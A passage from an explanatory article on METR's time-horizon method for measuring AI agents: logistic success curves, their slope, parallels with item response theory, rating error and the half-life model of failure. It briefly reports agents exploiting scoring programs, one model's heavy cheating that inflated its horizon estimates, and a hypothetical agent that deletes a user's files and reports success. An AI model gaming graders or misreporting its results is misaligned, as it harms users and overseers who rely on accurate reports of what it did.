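# What the shape of a model's success-versus-difficulty curve reveals about its failure modes

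## What a success-versus-difficulty curve shows

A success-versus-difficulty curve, or success curve, plots the probability that an AI model completes a task against the task's difficulty. It slopes downward because models fail more often at harder tasks. If the curve falls steeply, the model completes nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and nearly none beyond it. If it falls gradually, the model fails some easy tasks and completes some hard ones. Psychometricians draw the same kind of curve for people who take tests, using item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

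The curve's steepness matters to anyone deciding whether to check a model's work. Two models that each complete half of all one-hour tasks may have very different success rates on ten-minute tasks.

### How METR makes the curve

The best-known success curves for AI come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that rates a task's difficulty by human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a professional between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in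 the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using only example files to work out the rules.

METR measured human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates. The professionals were new to each task, which makes a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. The AI usually works on it for several times less than that.

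An agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it act over many steps, then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and the current procedure uses six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and METR converts graded scores using a threshold that represents human performance. People also review runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR's standard rule counts those as failures.

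### The formula

From these passes and fails METR fits one logistic curve for each agent:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time of the task, and *h* and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time: its 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls on either side of that point. Its meaning is clearest in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Taking natural logarithms gives

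$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

which is a straight line: every unit of ln *t* takes β off the log-odds. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 2^β, which is 2 when β is 1 and about 1.4 when β is 0.5. This slope belongs to the agent, unlike item discrimination in psychometrics, which belongs to the single test question.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%. Setting *p* = 0.8 in the first formula gives (*t*/*h*)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, and so

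$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is half of *h* when β = 2, a quarter when β = 1, and about a tenth when β = 0.6. The table shows this for agents that all have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 6 minutes | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | just under 4 minutes | 67% | 33% |

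All four agents have a one-hour horizon, but the agent with β = 0.5, whose curve is shallower, does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the agent with β = 1. It fails a third of the 15-minute tasks, compared with a fifth for the β = 1 agent, and completes a third of the four-hour tasks, again compared with a fifth.

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, including rates for which nobody has enough data. For *h* = 60 minutes, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds if β is 1 and less than half a second if β is 0.5. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the method's limits, rules out such estimates because they would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

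Kwa also warns in the note that the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of how the agent does on easy tasks, because two parameters fix the whole curve. If an agent gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter human time. The published 80% horizon then drops even though the agent has not become worse at tasks of any length.

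A straight line in the log-odds is also only roughly right. Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where their very short tasks give way to the longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere it rises almost linearly on the logarithmic scale. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Any horizon within the flat stretch is fragile, because a small change in success rate moves it a long way.

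### Measured horizons and the state of the suite

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in METR's original measurements. The ratio is almost four, which corresponds to a slope (β) of about 1. Across the models in their paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 1 and about 0.8. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, falls in the same range. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for it in *tdko's Shortform*, and these horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes imply a slope of about 0.8. GPT-5 could therefore do half of the tasks that take a person a little over two hours, but it could do four in five only when the tasks took under half an hour. The 25-minute horizon also lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and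 Fithian describe.

Later agents have much longer 50% horizons, but the estimates are much less certain. In his note, Kwa put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The interval was so wide because there were too few hard tasks. Locating the point where success crosses 50% requires tasks on both sides of it, and when an agent passes nearly every task, there are very few on the harder side.

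In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed or removed some tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. On this suite, Opus 4.5 kept nearly the same estimate, about 4.9 hours, with a narrower interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the next model, Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though she does not take the specific number literally. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, and this alone cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Since May, METR has labelled every value above 16 hours on the suite unreliable.

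A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent software. According to R&D World, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR endorsed none of the three estimates.

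Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor to the suite on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks restore some room at the hard end of the curve, but the horizontal axis is less precise because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the old suite's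 human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

All these figures are for tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and clearly specified and, until the November update, could be scored automatically. Kwa's note gives horizons for visual computer use that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Faisal also reports an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on real work by their staff. Naam estimated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. An agent's success curve differs from one collection of tasks to another, so its curve on a benchmark may be a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular person's work.

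### What the curve leaves out

Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve's height at human time *t* as the expected success rate of a single run on a task drawn at random from those with human time *t*. This rate averages over both the tasks of that length and the runs of each task. A height of 50% at two hours could therefore mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others.

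METR's data for GPT-5 fall between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining tasks. The curve alone does not show this split or which tasks belong to each group.

Scoring each run as pass or fail also discards information about when the agent failed and how much harm it did. An agent that misreads the instructions in its first minute gets the same score as one that works correctly for hours and makes a mistake at the last step. Likewise, an agent that stops halfway and reports that it is stuck adds the same single failure to the fit as one that deletes the user's files and reports success, even though the second outcome is worse for the user.

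A gradual fall therefore has at least three possible explanations, which can also occur together. The first is random error. A basketball player who makes nine free throws in ten is more likely to miss at least once the more she has to make in a row. The half-life model of agent failure similarly assumes a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The second is slips, such as when an accountant who has correctly added up thousands of columns types two digits in the wrong order. Slips lower the easy end of the curve, where success ought to be nearly certain. The third is task heterogeneity, which can produce a gradual fall without any randomness. Two crosswords may each take the average solver twenty minutes, though one is full of opera and the other is full of football. A solver who knows only football always finishes the football puzzle and never the opera puzzle,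 and across many mixed puzzles that solver's success rate declines gradually with the rated time.

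## What sets the slope, and how well it can be measured

Random error, slips and differences between tasks can each lower β, the slope that METR fits to an agent's results. Whether we can tell which of them is at work depends partly on what β measures and how accurately we can estimate it. Psychometricians have studied both issues since the 1940s, using students answering vocabulary questions rather than agents doing software tasks.

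### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A student who answers 20 of 30 questions correctly may be a strong student who took a hard test or a weaker one who took an easy test. Item response theory separates the two cases by giving every test-taker an ability, θ, and every question a difficulty, *b*, on one common scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960,

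$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (*b*) that make the observed answers most probable. A question gets a high difficulty estimate if able students miss it, and a student gets a high ability estimate by answering hard questions correctly.

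In Rasch's model a gap of one unit has the same effect on every question. The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum set out in 1968, drops this assumption:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The new number, *a*, is the question's discrimination. On a question with *a* = 2, students one unit above its difficulty answer correctly 88% of the time and students one unit below it 12% of the time. With *a* = 0.5 the figures are 62% and 38%, so the question barely separates stronger from weaker students. An ambiguously worded question can have a low *a*, and test designers usually remove such questions. A third parameter, *c*, sets a minimum success rate to account for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

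Researchers apply the same statistical models to AI. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, fitted the two-parameter model to the results of language models that wrote and checked logical proofs. On one of their proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH 500, an older mathematics benchmark, the same three models score between 87.6% and 91.5%, partly because it is too easy for all of them. The proof task separates them far better, which is a property of the task.

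METR's formula for the log-odds of success, β(ln *h* − ln *t*), has the same form as Birnbaum's, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, but its multiplier β is specific to the agent instead of the question. β describes how one agent's success changes from easier to harder tasks, while Birnbaum's item discrimination describes how success on one question changes from weaker to stronger test-takers. METR's model has no parameter for the discrimination of a single task. Alexander Barry, who examined the model's assumptions in a March 2026 research note for METR, lists task-specific discrimination among the variations he has not yet tried.

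If the slope varies by agent, two agents' curves can cross. Suppose one agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, and another has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.5. Their curves cross at 30 minutes, where each succeeds two times in three. On 15-minute tasks the agent with the shorter horizon does better, at 80% against 74%. Which agent is more capable therefore depends on the length of the task. Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of Rasch's model, thought that on a sound test an abler person should have the better chance on every question, and that test designers should discard material that produces crossing curves.

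### The test-taker's own curve

Psychometricians usually plot many people's success on one question. In the early 1940s, Charles Mosier instead looked at one person's success across questions of rising difficulty, as Trabin and Weiss (1979) recount in *The Person Response Curve*. For each person, he estimated the difficulty at which they got half the questions right and the spread of the curve around that point. He then checked whether the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions produced the same estimates. The reliability was 0.88 for the halfway point but only 0.55 for the spread, where 1 is perfect agreement. Trabin and Weiss suspect that this low figure is why nobody took up the subject again for 30 years.

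David Weiss came to the same idea independently in 1973, while designing computerised tests that adapt to the student. Two years later he and David Vale tested students twice and found that the curves from the two occasions shared 47% to 67% of their variance, so a person's curve was at least partly a stable trait.

In papers of 1977 and 1978, the Australian psychologist James Lumsden interpreted the slope as a measure of how steady a person's ability is from moment to moment, and called it "person reliability". He assumed that a question's difficulty is fixed and that the person's ability changes. It changes slowly with learning, over hours or days with mood, and from moment to moment in what he called tremors. In his model, a person answers correctly whenever their ability at that moment exceeds the question's difficulty. If the tremors are small, the curve is steep, because the person's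 ability is nearly always above the difficulty of an easy question and below that of a hard one. Larger tremors flatten the curve, because the same person sometimes misses easy questions and sometimes gets hard ones right.

Trabin and Weiss were more cautious about giving the slope a single interpretation. They drew curves for three imaginary students who each answer half of a test correctly. One gets every easy question right and every very hard question wrong. The other two miss about a fifth of the easiest questions and get some of the hardest right. Trabin and Weiss suggested that carelessness might explain the misses on easy questions and that guessing might explain the successes on hard ones. If a student did unexpectedly well on one stretch of difficult questions, they suggested, those questions might depend on a second ability that the student had. All of these departures flatten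 a single fitted curve, and its slope alone does not distinguish them.

They also tested the idea on 151 real students, who answered 216 vocabulary questions sorted into nine groups by difficulty. They predicted each student's whole curve from estimated ability and the known properties of the questions, without giving anyone a separate slope. The prediction fitted more than 90% of the students, so for most of this group, ability was enough to predict the shape of the curve.

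Rasch's followers regard a student with an unusual slope as one whom the model does not fit. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* (Bell, 1982) compared the two views using 319 secondary-school students' answers to 40 reading questions. Bell calculated each student's slope and, separately, a standard measure of how badly the student's answers fitted Rasch's model. The correlation was −0.84, so the students with the flattest curves were largely those with the worst fit. Lumsden's "low reliability" and the Rasch followers' "misfit" mostly described the same pattern of answers, in which students missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

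A person's curve also assumes that the questions can be ranked by difficulty. *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) assumes that this ranking is the same for everyone. That is often reasonable for school vocabulary. It is less safe when tasks for AI are ranked by how long they take humans, since an agent may find a tedious eight-hour calculation trivial and a ten-minute task with an awkward web page impossible.

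Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, proposed that the slope may be a property of the kind of ability being tested, rather than of the question or the test-taker. He expected tests of pitch discrimination to give steep curves for everybody, because a listener who can hear one small difference can hear all larger ones. He expected vocabulary tests to give shallow curves, because people pick up words from their own reading and work, and someone who knows a rare word may not know a more common one. On this view, a shallow curve on software tasks reflects the field as a whole, so it reveals little about any particular agent.

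### Why scatter flattens a curve

The vocabulary example illustrates the general mechanism. Difficulty ratings are averages, and a task rated at one hour may be much easier or harder than that for a given agent. Averaging over such tasks makes the agent's curve look flatter than it would if the ratings were exact.

Let *m* = ln *h* − ln *t*, where *h* is the agent's horizon and *t* is the task's rated time, and let ε be the amount by which the task's actual log-difficulty for the agent exceeds its rating. The agent's log-odds of success on that task are β(*m* − ε). METR cannot observe ε, but it can plot the average success rate over all tasks with the same rating. Suppose ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

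The average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is almost identical to Φ(*z*/1.7), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two never differ by more than about one percentage point, which is why psychometricians often write a factor of 1.7 into their equations. Now Φ(*z*/1.7) is the probability that *u*, a random draw from a standard normal distribution, falls below *z*/1.7. The agent therefore succeeds when

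$$u < \frac{\beta(m-\varepsilon)}{1.7}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad u + \frac{\beta\varepsilon}{1.7} < \frac{\beta m}{1.7}$$

The left side of the rearranged inequality is the sum of two independent normal quantities, so their variances add. The total is 1 + β²σ²/1.7², or 1 + 0.346β²σ². Dividing both sides by its square root turns the left side back into a standard normal draw. The right side is then what it was before, except that a smaller slope has replaced β:

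$$\beta_{\text{visible}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\beta^2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose an agent has β = 2 and the tasks have σ = 1.5. A standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural-log scale is a factor of about 4.5, so two-thirds of the tasks rated at one hour are as hard for this agent as typical tasks rated between 13 minutes and four and a half hours. The term under the root is 1 + 0.346 × 4 × 2.25 = 4.1, and its square root is about 2, so the visible slope is about 1. This spread in difficulty doesn't change the 50% horizon, because easier and harder tasks balance at that point, but it lowers the 80% horizon from half of the 50% horizon to a quarter of it. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 15, even though the agent's performance on each task is the same.

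Squaring both sides and inverting them gives a form that is easier to use on real data:

$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{visible}}^2} \approx \frac{1}{\beta^2} + 0.346\,\sigma^2$$

METR's original measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet implied a visible slope of about 1. Many pairs of β and σ produce that value.

| Slope without scatter (β) | Scatter (σ) | One standard deviation as a factor | Visible slope |
|---|---|---|---|
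| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.02 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Infinite | 1.70 | 5.5 | 1 |

In the top row the ratings are perfect, and the agent has a 20% chance of failing each task that is a quarter as long as its horizon. In the bottom row the agent always completes tasks below a fixed difficulty and always fails those above it, so the entire slope comes from scatter in the ratings. A fitted curve cannot distinguish these cases, but it does limit the scatter. If σ is above 1.7, even an agent with a perfectly sharp limit would have a visible slope below 1, so a visible slope of 1 rules out that much scatter.

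Nothing in the derivation requires the scatter to come from the tasks. Success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so if the agent's log-horizon moves up and down from attempt to attempt, as in Lumsden's theory, the same term appears. Errors in the human times enter it too. When the sources are independent and roughly normal, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{ability}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rating}} + \sigma^2_{\text{task}}$$

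If each source had a standard deviation of 0.87, together they would produce the 1.5 in the example. Alternatively, fluctuation in ability could account for the whole bottom row of the table. An agent with an average horizon of one hour would then have a momentary horizon between 11 minutes and five and a half hours on two-thirds of its attempts. Lumsden had already noticed how little the standard models differ. In *Variations on a theme by Thurstone* (1980), he derived three Rasch models and three two-parameter models from a single model of fluctuating judgments by restricting different parameters.

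These sources of scatter enter the formula in the same way but behave differently in practice. A fluctuating agent gives different results on repeated runs of the same task, while an error in the task's difficulty rating stays the same on every run. Timing human workers more accurately would reduce the rating error but not the agent's fluctuations.

Difficulty can also be calculated without human ratings. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gave twelve language models sequence-completion puzzles whose difficulty was calculated as the minimum length of a description of the pattern plus the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to carry it out. The models' success curves, which he calls agent characteristic curves, fall as the calculated difficulty rises. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was strong, at −0.79, but some puzzles were still easier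 or harder for the models than their calculated difficulty implied, so a difficulty scale without human raters also has scatter.

### Errors in the fit and in the human times

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made its slopes too shallow. Until then, METR's program chose the values of *h* and β that maximised the probability of the observed passes and fails, minus a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero, where success would not depend on difficulty.

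The effect on the horizon differed between strong and weak agents. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so the data mainly fix the curve at tasks shorter than its horizon, and the fit extrapolates from there. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of 30-minute tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at four and a half hours with a slope of 1, and at about five hours and 45 minutes with a slope of 0.9. A 10% error in the slope thus becomes a 28% error in the horizon. For weak agents, most of the data come from tasks longer than the horizon, so the same error shortens it. The 80% horizons fell for agents of all strengths. METR has since reduced the penalty so far that it has no practical effect.

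Errors in the human times are harder to remove. Barry measured them by comparing the times of different professionals on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with later measurements where METR had both. About 80% of individual completion times lay within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates lay within a factor of four. In the notation above, σ is 0.78 for a task with one completion time and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

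These figures give a rough estimate of how much the ratings flatten the curve. If every human time were an estimate, with σ = 1.05, removing the error would raise a visible slope of 1 to about 1.27. If one person had timed every task, the slope would rise to about 1.13. Both are well below 2, so on these numbers, imprecise human times explain only a modest part of the gradual fall, and most of it must come from the agents' own errors or from real differences between tasks.

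The flattening formula assumes that errors are balanced at each rated length, but the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. Similarly, the highest scores on a noisy test include many lucky ones. An agent that completes a "20-hour" task may have done 12 hours of work. This bias raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents, while flattening lowers the 80% horizons of all agents.

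To estimate the size of both effects, Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Since he could not remove the noise from the human times, he added more, creating 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels. He refitted the curve to each dataset and recorded how the horizon changed. He then extended the trend backwards, past the real data, to zero noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Together these changes raise the implied slope from about 0.6 to just under 0.8. The numbers are very uncertain because the method extrapolates into a region without data. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the simulated 50% horizons rose by between 0% and 150%. Overall, he thinks noise might inflate the leading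 models' 50% horizons by between 0% and 60% of their value, and that their 80% horizons are perhaps 20% too low. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

The choice of curve matters about as much. Barry refitted the results with about ten alternatives to METR's standard logistic curve. They included a curve capped at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on the simplest tasks, one based on the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model machine lifetimes, and several that follow local averages instead of a set formula. For Opus 4.6, the highest reasonable estimate was about 1.5 times the lowest for the 50% horizon and about twice the lowest for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's curve, which means a steeper fall. The logistic curve puts success on very short tasks close to 100%,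 so a few failures there are enough to flatten the whole fit.

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical decisions. When he left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Barry found no sign that it had memorised them. With so few long tasks, one cluster of similar problems can move the far end of the curve and change its slope.

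### One slope for all agents

Barry also compared how well the curves predicted results not used to fit them. METR's tasks come in families of similar problems. For each agent, he removed one family, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the agent's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. He scored the predictions by squared error and by the probability they assigned to the actual results.

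A model in which each agent has its own horizon but all agents share a single slope gave the best predictions by both measures. Barry had first moved each agent's slope only part of the way towards the average, and found that predictions kept improving the closer he moved the slopes to a single value.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with different scoring rules and task weightings, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures. Their shared-slope model is a form of Rasch's model, so their finding for software agents agrees with the position Wright defended for students. Trabin and Weiss's result also supports that position, since a model without personal slopes fitted over 90% of their students.

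The differences between agents' fitted slopes are more noise than information, at least with about 230 tasks, so a single model's slope is hard to interpret. Fitted separately, Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6, which would make it look unusually erratic, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. With the shared slope of about 0.84, the horizons are roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and just over an hour and a half. Changing the slope removes much of the model's apparent unreliability, even though its task results are the same. Barry's noise correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36% with the separate slope but by only 6% with the shared one, and the two corrected estimates agree to within 15 minutes.

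The flattening formula suggests that a shared slope can predict well even if some agents are much more consistent than others. With σ = 1.5, agents with slopes of 1.5, 2 and 4 on exactly rated tasks would have visible slopes of 0.90, 0.99 and 1.09. Scatter in the tasks shrinks the difference between the first and last agents from 2.5 to less than 0.2, which is too small to measure reliably with a few hundred tasks. If much of the scatter comes from the tasks and their ratings, it affects every agent that takes the test, and the shared slope is mainly a property of the test. Carroll's proposal about pitch and vocabulary fits this reading well.

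So a statement such as "this model's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon" is weak evidence about the model. Mosier had the same problem measuring people in the 1940s, when his test measured their ability well but their variability badly. The average slope over many agents is more trustworthy, and it shows that success on this suite falls gradually as the tasks take humans longer, whatever the reason.

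### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even a shared slope assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found breaks this assumption. To detect it, they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_{\text{agent}} - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the agent's ability, β is the shared slope, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. All 26 agents share the same *f*, which is a monotone spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces that can bend but never turns downwards. Barry had also tried splines, but he fitted a separate one for each agent, and they predicted no better than the shared-slope logistic curve. One agent's results are too few to determine a flexible curve, but 26 agents attempting the same tasks provide much more evidence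 about the tasks.

A second, fuller model gives each task its own difficulty, which may differ from the difficulty predicted from its human time. It also allows tasks from one family to be harder or easier together. Nguyen and Fithian obtain a success curve from this model by averaging over the scatter in difficulty, as in the derivation of the flattening formula, but they do so numerically and let the amount of scatter change with human time.

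Both models show the flat stretch and predicted unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are almost the same.

Because of the flat stretch, the affected agents can have a shallow slope without being erratic. If success hardly varies on tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, an agent with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than two minutes. Its 80% horizon is then less than a seventh of its 50% horizon, which would give a slope below 0.7 under METR's formula.

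Nguyen and Fithian leave open why the difficulty levels off. They write that when tasks vary widely in difficulty but human time does not predict which ones are hard, either difficulty is inherently hard to predict or human time is the wrong predictor. They cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. In a field like that, tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty, so every agent's curve will be shallow.

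After rescaling, the ability estimates from their fuller model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the fuller model's own horizons do. METR's straight-line fit averages over the whole suite, so a local flat stretch barely changes an agent's overall ranking. The result suggests that METR's figures are a very good measure of general ability on these tasks but a less exact measure of the task length, in human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

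The relation between human time and difficulty could also change beyond 30 hours, where METR's older suite ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line should continue for longer tasks, and warn that it could flatten again or suddenly steepen. A logistic fit would hide either change because it has the same shape whatever the tasks are like.

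## Random error at each step of a task

If an agent has a small chance of failing at each step of a task, its success rate falls as tasks get longer, even when no single step is hard. How steeply it falls depends on whether the chance of failure at each step stays the same, shrinks or grows as the task goes on.

### The half-life model

The simplest assumption, proposed by Ord (2025) in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, is that each agent has a constant chance of failing in every minute a human would need for the task, however long the agent itself takes. Ord borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next short stretch of time given no failure so far. In Ord's model, the hazard is a fixed number λ per human-minute.

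To get the success curve, divide a task of *t* minutes into *n* equal pieces. The agent fails each piece with probability λ*t*/*n* and must get through all of them, so it succeeds with probability (1 − λ*t*/*n*)^*n*. As the pieces become smaller, this approaches

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

The 50% horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a half-life of one hour (a hazard of about 1.2% per minute) completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because e^(−2λ*t*) is the square of e^(−λ*t*). An agent that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks therefore completes 81% of twenty-minute tasks.

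The horizons for other success rates follow from *h* alone. Success is 80% when λ*t* = −ln 0.8, so the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon.

Ord used the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both. This assumes that every part of the task is necessary and that the agent rarely repairs an earlier failure. Dividing the task more finely does not change the risk, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

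Ord drew exponential curves over the success rates that Kwa and colleagues had published for six agents. Judged by eye, the curves fitted about as well as METR's logistic ones, better for some agents and worse for others, although they have one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the exponential curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

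An exponential curve can also arise without any randomness between runs. Suppose an agent always fails at 1% of the subtasks that occur in software work and always succeeds at the rest. If a task consists of *n* subtasks drawn at random, the agent can complete it with probability 0.99^*n*, the same exponential decline. Yet on any particular task, this agent would either succeed every time or fail every time.

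### How steep a constant rate makes the curve

In METR's formula, an 80% horizon that is 0.32 times the 50% horizon corresponds to a slope β of about 1.2. An exponential curve is not exactly logistic, so its slope changes along the way. Differentiating the log-odds of success with respect to ln *t* gives the slope at each point:

$$\beta(t) = \frac{\lambda t}{1-e^{-\lambda t}}$$

If all tasks share one constant hazard, the slope is close to 1 for very short tasks and rises to 1.1 where success is 80%, 1.4 where it is 50% and 2 where it is 20%. It is never below 1, but the single slope that best fits METR's agents together is about 0.84, and many of the separately fitted slopes are lower. A shared constant hazard therefore makes the curve too steep. For GPT-5, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR measured 25 minutes.

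People's results depart further from the constant-hazard model. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph may combine people of different abilities, each with their own constant hazard.

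### Fits with a falling hazard

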